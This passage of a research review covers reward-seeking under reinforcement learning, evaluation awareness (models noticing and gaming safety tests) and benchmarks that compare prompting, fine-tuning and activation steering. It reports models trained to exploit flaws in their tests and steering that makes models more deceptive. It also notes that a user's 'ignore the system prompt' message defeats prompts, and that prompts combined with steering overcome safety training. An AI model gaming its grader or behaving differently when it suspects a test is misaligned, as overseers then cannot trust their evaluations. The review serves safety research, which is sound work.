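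Experiments with models trained to cheat provide more direct evidence of a cause, because the training itself made a difference. Before this training, gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests shifted by 86 points. Kimi K2.5 shifted by 2 points before the training and 15 points after it. However, training a model to cheat is a more extreme intervention than ordinary reinforcement learning.

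These experiments all measured behaviour, but Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's measurements of what its models represent internally. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading the activations found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Claude Fable 5's representations distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from other tasks, and the distinction grew during training. When Anthropic steered against the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. The grader therefore seems to be a latent variable in that model, though the evidence comes only from Anthropic.

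### Why reinforcement learning might favour the grader

In the two-variable model, one example that separated truth from confidence was enough to make training selective. The same remedy doesn't stop a model from learning to please the grader. Let h₁ be 1 if a response is what the developer wants, and h₂ be 1 if the grader will reward it. Most training examples have the same value for both, so they fit either aim. The values differ when the grader makes a mistake, and the reward then favours h₂. Correcting the grader fixes the reward but makes the two values equal again, so the example no longer distinguishes the two aims.

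Varied training could even make the problem worse. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a simpler toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very unlikely at first.

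To see why, suppose a developer has enough computation for 100,000 training responses, split evenly among environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward on at most 10,000 responses. With 1,000 environments, the limit is 100. A strategy that works in every environment can earn reward on all 100,000 in both cases. More variety therefore gives reward-seeking, which is a general strategy, an advantage over narrow tricks. Doing what the user intends is also a general strategy, so the argument favours reward-seeking over genuine helpfulness much less clearly.

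The trend in o3 is consistent with this prediction but isn't a test of it, because the researchers didn't compare that training run with a less varied one. To test it directly, researchers could train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, using the same amount of compute for each.

How common a trait is when reinforcement learning begins matters too. Developers have reported that most behaviour relevant to safety is already present after SFT. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) agrees that behaviour at that stage is predictive, but finds that reinforcement learning can change its frequency dramatically. The report describes this change with an equation borrowed from population genetics:

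dL/dt ≈ 2kgp(1 − p)

Here p is the share of responses that show a behaviour, L is the log-odds of p, and k is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The selective advantage, g, is the behaviour's average reward minus that of the alternatives, in standard deviations. The equation applies to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

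The factor p(1 − p) is 0.0099 when 1% of responses show the behaviour and 0.25 when half do, so the log-odds change about 25 times as fast at 50% as at 1%. If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. A developer could therefore delay the spread of an unwanted behaviour by making it rarer during SFT, but reinforcement learning will still spread it as long as it earns extra reward and hasn't disappeared.

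Training can change how common a trait is even if the reward doesn't measure it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simulated model that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts, a system small enough to calculate every effect exactly. The reward stayed the same while the set of actions that carried a trait varied. Traits that correlated positively with the reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. Agreement rose for the same reason in the earlier calculation, where only warmth earned a reward.

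Equations like these could help developers determine which stage of training produced a trait. But applying them to a commercial model requires its saved checkpoints and reward records, which companies seldom publish.

### Awareness of being tested

Many of these measurements assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. That assumption fails if the model recognizes the test and changes its behaviour. Researchers call recognizing a test "evaluation awareness" and measure it by reading the model's written reasoning or examining its activations.

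Apollo Research (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models that wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. According to Anthropic's own report, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo gave Opus 4.6's strong awareness of tests as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Evaluation awareness is evidently not limited to one company's training method.

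Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, was aware of being tested, both in its writing and in its activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the company's findings, reports that the model commented on being tested more often than Opus 4.6 did, a relative increase of about 30%. Anthropic attributes the increase more to extra refusals and their different wording than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests. From the activations, the company concluded that in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

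The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that tests models before release, found a much higher figure. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

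The rise from 29% to 96% isn't a trend, because the models, tests and measurement methods differ. The counting method alone can change the rate greatly. Suppose an automated tester rewinds a conversation whenever the model mentions a test, producing three versions, and the model mentions a test only in the first two. The rate is 100% if a mention in any version counts, 67% if we average over the versions, and 0% if only the last version counts.

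AISI's figure is independent of the company that made the model, whereas the estimate from activations comes only from Anthropic. Neither shows which part of training made the models aware of tests. A model could learn what tests look like from text about AI research during pretraining, or from the artificial tasks it meets during reinforcement learning. Researchers would have to run the same tests on checkpoints from each stage to distinguish these explanations. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 review, treats awareness of tests as part of a model's more general awareness of its own situation. If so, a developer may find it hard to train away without also affecting knowledge the model needs for its work.

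### Making a test look real, or suppressing the suspicion

Testers can try to reduce evaluation awareness by changing the text a model sees. The simplest way is to say that the conversation is real, but by Bayes' rule, that statement is evidence of a test if it is more common in tests than in real use. Suppose a model initially assigns equal probability to a test and a real conversation, and the sentence "this is not a test" appears in 10% of tests and 1% of real conversations. After reading it, the model should put the probability of a test at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%.

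More realistic surroundings can work better. AISI built on Petri, Anthropic's open-source framework for testing alignment, to simulate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often in this setting than in Petri itself. Changes in text can therefore reduce the suspicion that models express. This doesn't show how much the internal representation weakened, because a model can represent the possibility of a test without mentioning it, as Mythos Preview did.

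Activation steering can weaken a model's representation of evaluation awareness without adding a statement to the prompt that the model might not treat as true. The commentary *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* reports that Anthropic inhibited the representations associated with evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and became slightly more deceptive, and the effect was consistent.

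The obvious interpretation is that Mythos Preview behaves a little better when it suspects a test, but the same result could occur if the steering also weakened a general wariness that helps the model notice harmful requests. Tests and attempts at misuse both often involve unusual or suspicious instructions, so the model's representations of the two may overlap. Experimenters could check this by measuring how well the steered model recognizes misuse when nothing suggests a test, and by steering with random vectors of the same length. If recognition gets worse, the steered model's behaviour isn't a reliable guide to how the unsteered model would act in real use.

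## Benchmarks comparing prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering

Most developers want to make ordinary changes to a model's output, such as its tone or topic, rather than hide a test from the model. Researchers have compared prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering on these changes using the same scoring, and prompts have usually done best. This is evidence against the claim that prompts are coarse, at least when the methods are judged by the output text.

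### AxBench

Many later comparisons build on the *AXBENCH* benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The task is to work a concept, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, into a model's answers to unrelated instructions. The benchmark uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in two of Google's chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept has 144 training examples, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contain the concept. The data needed no human labels and cost less than $0.00006 per example, or less than a cent per concept.

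For the prompting method, the researchers had a language model write a prompt about the concept and placed it before the instruction. For the steering methods, they tried 14 strengths per concept, picked the one that worked best on five instructions and scored it on five others. Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to adjust, so only steering could benefit from this selection.

A language model then judged each answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

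H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Three ratings of 2 give an overall score of 2. If the concept rating drops to 1, the score is 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, compared with 1.67 for an ordinary average. If it drops to 0, the score is 0, compared with 1.33. A method therefore scores 0 for a fluent answer that lacks the concept, or for a broken answer that repeats it.

The table gives the average scores for each model and overall. LoReFT learns a small edit to the activations at the prompt's tokens, LoRA learns a small add-on to the weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a single steering vector.

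| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights (20 concepts) | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

An answer's overall score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so an average of 0.239 means at least 76% of the answers steered with a difference of averages had a zero on one of the three ratings. Stronger steering always made models follow instructions less well, and in the earlier layers it raised the concept rating only up to a point. For most concepts, apparently only a narrow range of strengths added the concept without spoiling the answer.

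Prompting's lead over fine-tuning comes almost entirely from the larger model. On the smaller one, Gemma-2-2B, prompting did no better than LoReFT. Wu, Arora and colleagues group LoReFT with fine-tuning, but it changes the model's activations and leaves its weights alone, so the runner-up to prompting was a method that acts on the model's internals.

The benchmark also tests how well each method detects a concept in a text, and the results suggest that a direction that detects a concept well may be bad at steering toward it. The difference of averages had the best detection score, 0.942 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but was poor at steering. Choosing the sparse autoencoder feature that best detected each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

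### Broad aims and exact wording

The benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, called SteerEval, separates broad targets from narrow ones. It has 72 concepts from three domains (personality, sentiment and features of language), divided equally among three levels. For autonomy, a personality trait, the targets are:

- Level 1, what to express: autonomy.
- Level 2, how to express it: present decisions as one's own choice.
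- Level 3, the exact wording: include the word "self-authored".

GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers for concept, instruction and fluency from 0 to 4, and the overall score is again a harmonic mean. These are the averages over the three domains on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
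| Vector trained on pairs of answers (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The paper's text reports a fall from 2.76 to 0.07 for the difference-of-averages method, but the averages shown here come from the paper's detailed results. By either set of figures, the method matched prompting on broad aims and had almost no effect on exact wording.

A plausible reason is that a constant push at every token suits a quality that runs through a whole answer, such as enthusiasm, while a required word needs a strong push at one point and none afterwards. The trained vector did much better than the difference of averages at level 3, so part of the failure comes from how researchers compute the vector. But on the other two models tested, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vector scored only about 1.0 at that level.

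Adding three written examples to the prompt also raised Llama-3.1-8B's level 3 score on features of language from 2.10 to 3.15. Further examples helped little at that level and sometimes made results worse, perhaps because the model copied accidental details from them.

If the developer with the flattering chatbot has a broad aim, such as "Flatter less", a steering vector may work as well as a prompt, but the prompt has a large advantage for a rule about wording, such as "Don't open with a compliment".

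### Prompts that have to control two properties

Prompts do worse when they have to set two properties at once. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) prompted three models of 11 to 14 billion parameters to write at five levels of a property, from 0 (absent) to 4 (as strong as possible). They then added a second property at a fixed level and checked whether the models could still vary the first.

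GPT-4.1 compared the answers in pairs, which gave a ranking of the five. The researchers measured how well that ranking matched the intended one with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of levels and d is the gap between an answer's intended and judged rank. A perfect match gives ρ = 1. If the judge swaps two neighbouring levels out of five, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The table shows average correlations for story writing, first with the property alone and then with the other property held at a fixed level.

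| Property varied (property fixed) | Llama 3.2-11B | Gemma 3-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.81 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Persuasiveness (humour) | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Clarity (politeness) | 0.45 → −0.01 | 0.92 → 0.35 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| Politeness (clarity) | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 0.96 → 0.95 |

The single-property results are good evidence that prompts can control how strongly a text shows a property. Gemma and Qwen had correlations of at least 0.87 on every property except clarity across all three writing tasks. The correlation measures only order, though, so the step from level 1 to level 2 could be much larger than the step from level 3 to level 4.

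The drops with a second property suggest interference, but they don't show where it arises. The model may represent humour and persuasiveness in overlapping ways, or it may follow longer instructions less well. The two properties may also conflict in the text, since a story full of jokes has less room for persuasion. Qwen lost little on most of these pairs, so not all prompting has this problem. Labroo and colleagues tested only prompts, so their results don't show whether two steering vectors would interfere less. They note that their test doesn't depend on whether a model separates the properties internally, because users care only whether each property follows its setting.

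### Combining a prompt with a vector

Developers can combine prompts with steering. Braun and colleagues also used both together in their experiments on summaries, which covered 13 models from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They computed each steering vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property.

In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, prompts moved the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.27 or −0.30, depending on the direction requested. Steering at strength 1 had about the same effect, and at strength 2 it reached 0.79 and −0.55. But strong steering also led models to invent facts, often happy or unhappy events that suited the requested tone. Changing readability led to fewer inventions, probably because a writer can simplify a sentence without adding facts.

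Adding a suitable prompt reduced the steering needed. Gemma 3-12B needed a steering strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by 0.5 in either direction, but a strength of only 0.5 when a prompt asked for the same change. This fits the earlier account by Bigelow and colleagues, in which the effects of prompts and steering add up in a single log-odds. At any given strength, the combination damaged the text more than steering alone, so its advantage is that developers can use a lower strength.

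Combining steering with prompting also overcame safety training. Steering alone made the models toxic only at strengths that reduced the text to repeated insults. Moderate steering with a prompt for toxicity produced toxic summaries that were still readable.

### Better steering methods

Since AxBench appeared, several groups have tried to make activation steering match prompting. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, the method used to train the vector in the SteerEval table. RePS learns from pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training favours the answer with the concept when the vector is active, and the other answer when the vector's direction is removed from the model's activations.

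In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) add the steering vector only to a few tokens of the prompt, typically the first two and the last two on the largest model, and not to the response. Their method also learns the steering strength during training, so developers don't have to search for it separately for each concept.

The table compares both methods with prompting on AxBench's concepts. The Gemma-2 figures come from the layer where RePS did better.

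| Model | Prompt | RePS vector at every token | Vector at a few prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.803 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.905 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | not tested |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.060 | 0.947 | 1.102 |

*HyperSteer* trains a second network to produce a steering vector for each user request from a written description of the concept and the steered model's activations on that request. After training on about 16,000 descriptions, it scored 1.091 on Gemma-2-9B for concepts from its training data, slightly above the 1.075 for prompts. For new concepts, it scored 0.934, compared with 1.091 for prompts. The comparison on new concepts is closer to ordinary use, because a developer can write a prompt for a new concept immediately. The prompt-imitating add-on in *Steer Like the LLM* also does well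 on AxBench.

ReFT-r1, RePS, the prompt-only vectors and *HyperSteer* all improve steering by training on text, with a loss that depends on the probability of example answers, as in supervised fine-tuning. They restrict the change to one vector, but the loss doesn't require that vector to correspond to a single latent variable. Their higher scores therefore came partly from giving up the requirement to target a specific variable, which was supposed to distinguish steering from training on outputs.

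### Sparse autoencoders with better labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) respond to AxBench's poor result for sparse autoencoders by arguing that many features had the wrong labels. AxBench used labels generated automatically by a language model, which describes what activates each feature. Wu, Arora and colleagues had themselves warned that such labels lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

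Jørgensen and Hansen instead used labels written by people. Users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and the researchers looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They also screened for features likely to influence the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On Gemma-2-9B, features for several forums steered about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench. They still did worse than prompts, which also did better with the simpler labels.

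Feature steering scored almost as well as prompting on the concept rating alone. Its remaining disadvantage was mostly the damage it did to the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

AxBench starts from a sample of concepts and measures how well each concept's feature steers the model towards it, while the new procedure keeps only the 50 pairs of features and tags that match best. Its result therefore shows that some features steer well. But a developer who wants to reduce flattery needs a feature for flattery, and those 50 pairs may not include one.

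### Judges and concepts

Language models do most of the scoring in these benchmarks, and they make mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found that some answers clearly contained the concept but got a concept rating of 0. Because the ratings are combined with a harmonic mean, this makes the whole score 0. In a small trial, Danish students were more generous than GPT-4o-mini on some ratings, but the judge showed no clear sign of favouring one steering method over another. Labroo and colleagues first had their judge rank all the answers at once, but it ranked the first answer it was shown last far too often, so they switched to having it compare two answers at a time, in both orders.

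Using one model in several roles can also bias a benchmark, though less visibly. GPT-4o-mini wrote AxBench's training answers and judged the results in later experiments on the benchmark. Wu, Yu and colleagues also used it to write prompts for suppressing a concept. If its outputs mention a concept such as apple trees in an unusual way, methods that reproduce that pattern will score better. This could favor both prompts and trained vectors over a difference of averages, although it can hardly explain a gap as large as 0.894 against 0.239.

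The choice of concepts probably affects the results more. Many of AxBench's concepts concern particular words or topics, and SteerEval shows that simple steering is weakest on narrow targets. Steering would have scored better on a benchmark made of broad traits. AxBench also tests adding a concept, whereas developers often want to remove one.

Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested removal. Under normal conditions, prompts again did better, scoring 1.258 on Gemma-3-27B against 1.031 for RePS. But when a user's message told the model to ignore its system prompt, the vector scored 0.734 and the prompt 0.275, in a test of 20 rules of the kind found in system prompts. A vector isn't part of the conversation, so a user can't countermand it just by telling the model to ignore it. The prompt scored lower on the 27-billion-parameter model than on the 12-billion one, and the researchers suggest that models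 that are better at following instructions are also better at following the instruction to ignore the system prompt.

### Whether prompting's lead grows with model size

In AxBench, prompting seems to benefit more than steering from a larger model. Its score rose from 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the scores of the simple steering methods stayed about the same. Prompting also gained more from model size than steering did in Braun and colleagues' tests on summaries, but only enough to match steering.

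The RePS results suggest that prompting's lead over the vector stops growing beyond 9 billion parameters. The vector reached 108% of the prompt's score on the 2-billion-parameter model, 83% at 9 billion, 83% at 12 billion and 82% at 27 billion. But the 12- and 27-billion models belong to a newer family, and the researchers tested them on only 100 concepts and let them write up to 768 tokens instead of 128, which leaves more room to fit in a concept. On Qwen2.5-32B, the vector applied at a few prompt tokens came out slightly ahead, but that test also covered only 100 concepts.

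In July 2025, AxBench's lead author, Wu, still judged that steering had narrowed the gap without closing it. Wu (2025) also argues in *On representation steering* that saving computation is a weak reason to use steering, because a short prompt adds a negligible amount in a long conversation. In some later results, steering ties or wins by a small margin, so the ranking now depends on the method and the model. The models tested are also small compared with the leading commercial ones, which follow written instructions much better. Better instruction-following probably helps prompts, but the trend from 2 to 32 billion parameters isn't enough to estimate by how much.

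### What a high score can hide

These scores measure output granularity, and to some extent strength control. They are nearly silent on selectivity, because the judges see only the answers.

Bao and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-32B towards 50 unrelated concepts while it worked on arithmetic word problems and multiple-choice general knowledge questions. The table lists its accuracy alongside the AxBench scores of the same methods. Bao and colleagues trained the strength and direction of both vectors jointly.

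| Method | AxBench score | Arithmetic | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 97.0% | 74.0% |
| Prompt | 1.060 | 93.4% | 63.8% |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 1.102 | 79.2% | 59.2% |
| Vector at every token | 0.982 | 6.9% | 39.2% |

A vector with nearly the same AxBench score as the prompt almost eliminated the model's ability to do arithmetic. Some loss is unavoidable when a model has to mention a bridge while adding up prices. But the prompt required the same and lowered the arithmetic score by only 3.6 points, so it was more selective by this broad measure of side effects. It also did better at including the concept in the answers to those problems, scoring 1.47 to the four-token vector's 1.08.

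Arithmetic accuracy is still measured from the model's text, so the comparison shows that the prompt left an ability largely intact, but not how many internal variables it changed. Side effects on particular traits can also mislead. Steering toxicity affected sentiment, but when Braun and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B towards negative sentiment, toxicity hardly changed. The angle between the two directions can't fully explain this asymmetry, because their overlap is the same whichever one a developer steers along. A simpler explanation is that insults are nearly always negative, but negative text such as bad news is seldom insulting.

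AxBench already contains most of what a test of selectivity would need, because its simple difference-of-averages directions detect their concepts well. Experimenters could run the same answer through a model with a prompt for a concept, with a steering vector for it, and with neither. They could then count how many of the other 499 concepts had changed in strength, measured along their directions, after allowing for overlap with the target's direction. Using the same answer each time would keep differences in wording from being mistaken for differences inside the model.

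## Acting on internal variables directly: how precise it is

Measuring side effects along concept directions makes sense only if each direction corresponds to one concept. The criticism of prompts and training depends on the same assumption, because the tool they are compared with is supposed to change one variable at a time. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Recent experiments show that steering can be quite selective, but also that a vector can steer well without corresponding to the intended variable.

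### One vector, four tasks

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a stronger property appears as a longer step in the same direction, and two properties together appear as the sum of their vectors. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports exceptions to both rules. Hewitt used gradient descent to search for vectors that made chosen responses more probable, with a KL penalty to limit other changes. One vector, applied at four strengths, steered for a different single task at each, such as writing with negative sentiment. In another experiment, two vectors each steered for a different task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task.

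A small example shows how this can happen. Let x be the distance that steering moves an activation along one direction, and suppose that later layers compute two tendencies from it:

A = max(0, 1 − |x − 1|)

B = max(0, 1 − |x − 3|)

At x = 1, A is 1 and B is 0, while at x = 3, A is 0 and B is 1. Tripling the strength therefore replaces the first behaviour with the second instead of intensifying it. Adding two steering changes together can go wrong in a similar way. If steering sets two coordinates, a and b, and later layers compute max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a) and max(0, a + b − 1), then (1, 0) triggers only the first behaviour, (0, 1) only the second, and their sum (1, 1) only the third. A neural network can easily build functions like these, because each needs only a few neurons.

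This result weakens the earlier argument that perpendicular directions guarantee selectivity, because a developer can't predict what the later layers will do from the angle between two directions. It also shows that successful steering is poor evidence for a latent variable, because Hewitt's vector changed the model's behaviour on four tasks that nobody would consider one variable.

One could object that Hewitt searched for these vectors, and that they may push activations to values that ordinary text never produces. Hewitt answers that a difference of averages is no more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better and do less damage. This is a good defense of the vectors as steering tools, since the best vectors in the benchmarks also came from gradient descent, but it doesn't show that the model uses one direction for four purposes when nobody is steering it.

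Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, and that adding vectors and reading activations with linear probes both work well, but recommends testing each intervention thoroughly instead of assuming linearity. The developer with the flattering chatbot would therefore test a vector at the strength it will be used at, then again together with any other vector.

Shukla compared steering vectors with sparse autoencoder features for the same concepts in *Behavior Is Not Representation*. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the matching feature was among a vector's top 20 features in at most 0.4% of cases. The vectors may be at fault, but the features may be too, since Jørgensen and Hansen had already found that many features are mislabeled.

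### Inputs on which a vector fails

Even a vector that works on average can fail on particular inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the difference between the average for answers that show the behaviour and the average for answers that don't, and Braun built the vectors from seven types of prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a paper on the same experiments, reports that all seven types helped on average, but that the effects on individual questions varied widely and were often the opposite of what was intended.

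Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how reliable a vector will be. One is how well the differences from separate examples agree in direction. Suppose three examples give differences of 2, 2 and −1 along some axis. Their average is 1, so the vector points the right way for the first two and the wrong way for the third, and questions like the third will tend to respond in reverse. The other property is how cleanly the two groups of activations separate along the vector. A standard measure is

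d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical spread within a group)

If the two groups' averages are 3 apart and the spread is 1, d′ is 3 and the groups hardly overlap. With a spread of 6, d′ is 0.5 and they overlap heavily.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of the model's representation of the behaviour. The evidence is correlational, but both measures are useful warnings because a developer can compute them before steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proposes a more specific account, in which activations lie around a central axis and only those in a "sensitive sector" respond to steering.

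The seven types of prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions yet worked about equally well, and on the same sets of questions. This is roughly the reverse of Hewitt's result, because here several directions produce one behaviour. This could happen because later layers ignore part of what a vector changes. If they use only the first coordinate, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.2. A developer who picks the second vector also changes the second coordinate by 5, and a test of the target behaviour won't reveal that change.

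### Traits that steer well and characters that don't

Some behaviours are much easier to steer than others. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* made a vector for each of 50 behaviours from 200 examples, added it at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, and compared the effect with that of a one-line prompt. GPT-4.1 scored the answers to 1,000 questions per behaviour from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed that behaviour.

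| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The paper's explanation is that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply Marie Curie's biography. A prompt that names her lets the model use everything it has learned about her. Results were mixed on a fifth group, rules of style, where steering produced double spacing but often failed to produce capital letters.

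Sycophancy was among the behaviours where steering improved most over prompting. This is encouraging for controlling flattery, although the study made models more sycophantic, not less. The high trait scores also came with less relevant and less coherent answers. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths that no developer would choose.

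The study found no relation between the separation of the two groups of examples and steering success (a correlation of −0.045), which seems to contradict Braun. The two probably measured different things. Braun's measure, d′, divides the difference between the group averages by the spread within each group, while this study used the raw difference. A gap of 6 with a spread of 6 is therefore larger than a gap of 3 with a spread of 1 on the raw measure, but its d′ is only 1, compared with 3. Braun also tested steering with two-choice questions, while this study used written answers.

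### What a model says about risk and what it chooses

A vector can also seem to work when the developer talks to the model, yet fail to change the model's behaviour as intended. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from risk. They measured the models' choices with two games, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward until a loss wipes it out. To measure what the models said about themselves, they used a general personality questionnaire and another about willingness to take risks.

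The researchers built vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups. For each vector they computed

swing = (result at strength +α) − (result at strength −α)

and divided it by the standard deviation of the swings that random vectors produced. They counted an effect as real only if it was more than 3.5 such units from the random average. The table shows the median for each group.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on statements |
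|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk questionnaire), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Across 40 combinations of method, model and game, vectors from descriptions and profiles changed the models' statements in 31 but never had a real effect on their choices. Vectors from the models' own choices did the reverse. One of the description-based methods uses the persona-vector recipe, so developers who use it should check what the model does as well as how it describes itself. Prompts showed a similar pattern, so steering isn't the cause of the gap between statements and choices.

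Instructions seemed to affect both, but much of that effect came from cues about quantity, such as "flip as many cards as possible". The researchers projected twelve surface features, including these cues, out of each vector, as concept ablation does with activations. The instruction vectors then kept 32% of their effect on choices, while the vectors from the models' own choices kept 74%. The vectors from choices kept 7% of their effect when the researchers tried them on the other game, so they seem to encode a policy for one game more than a general willingness to take risks.

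Kocielnik and colleagues combined the directions for choices and statements, which were nearly perpendicular. Adding the two vectors together moved choices and statements in the same direction in 91% of cases. Reversing the sign of the statement vector made the models report more risk-taking while choosing less risk, or the other way round, in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model.

This is some of the best evidence that steering can be selective. A vector greatly changed what the models chose but hardly affected what they said about themselves. The study also shows that a vector's name can mislead, because a developer could reasonably have called any of the nine "risk-taking". It covers only one trait and reads each choice from the probabilities of possible answers, so it doesn't show how steering would affect a long task.

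The instruction vectors and own-choice vectors were perpendicular, but later layers apparently use some of the same directions to act on both. When the researchers subtracted each group's directions from the other group's vectors, the vectors kept 92% of their effect on choices. When the researchers instead removed those directions from the model's activations at every layer, the effects fell to 61% and 40%.

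### Training with an internal term

Developers can also combine training with a direct constraint on activations. This is the main reply to the complaint that fine-tuning is blind to what happens inside a model, although some methods with "representation" in their names only partly answer it. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) is an example. LoReFT, the version that came second to prompting on AxBench, uses the edit

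h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a few perpendicular directions of length 1, and the edit replaces the coordinates of the activation h along them with Wh + b. If R contains only the direction (1, 0) and Wh + b is 2, the activation (0.5, 3) becomes (2, 3). The edit therefore changes that layer's activation only along the chosen directions. But training adjusts R, W and b to make example responses more probable, as in SFT, and that loss doesn't require the directions to match one variable.

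Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 to stop models from producing harmful text, put the activation into the loss itself. With h₀ for the original model's activation and h for that of the model in training, the loss is

L = a · max(0, cos(h(x⁻), h₀(x⁻))) + c · ‖h(x⁺) − h₀(x⁺)‖

Here x⁻ is harmful text, x⁺ is ordinary text, and a and c set the balance between the two terms. At the start, h and h₀ are equal, so the cosine is 1 and the second term is 0. Training then turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction until the cosine reaches 0, while the second term holds the activations on ordinary text in place.

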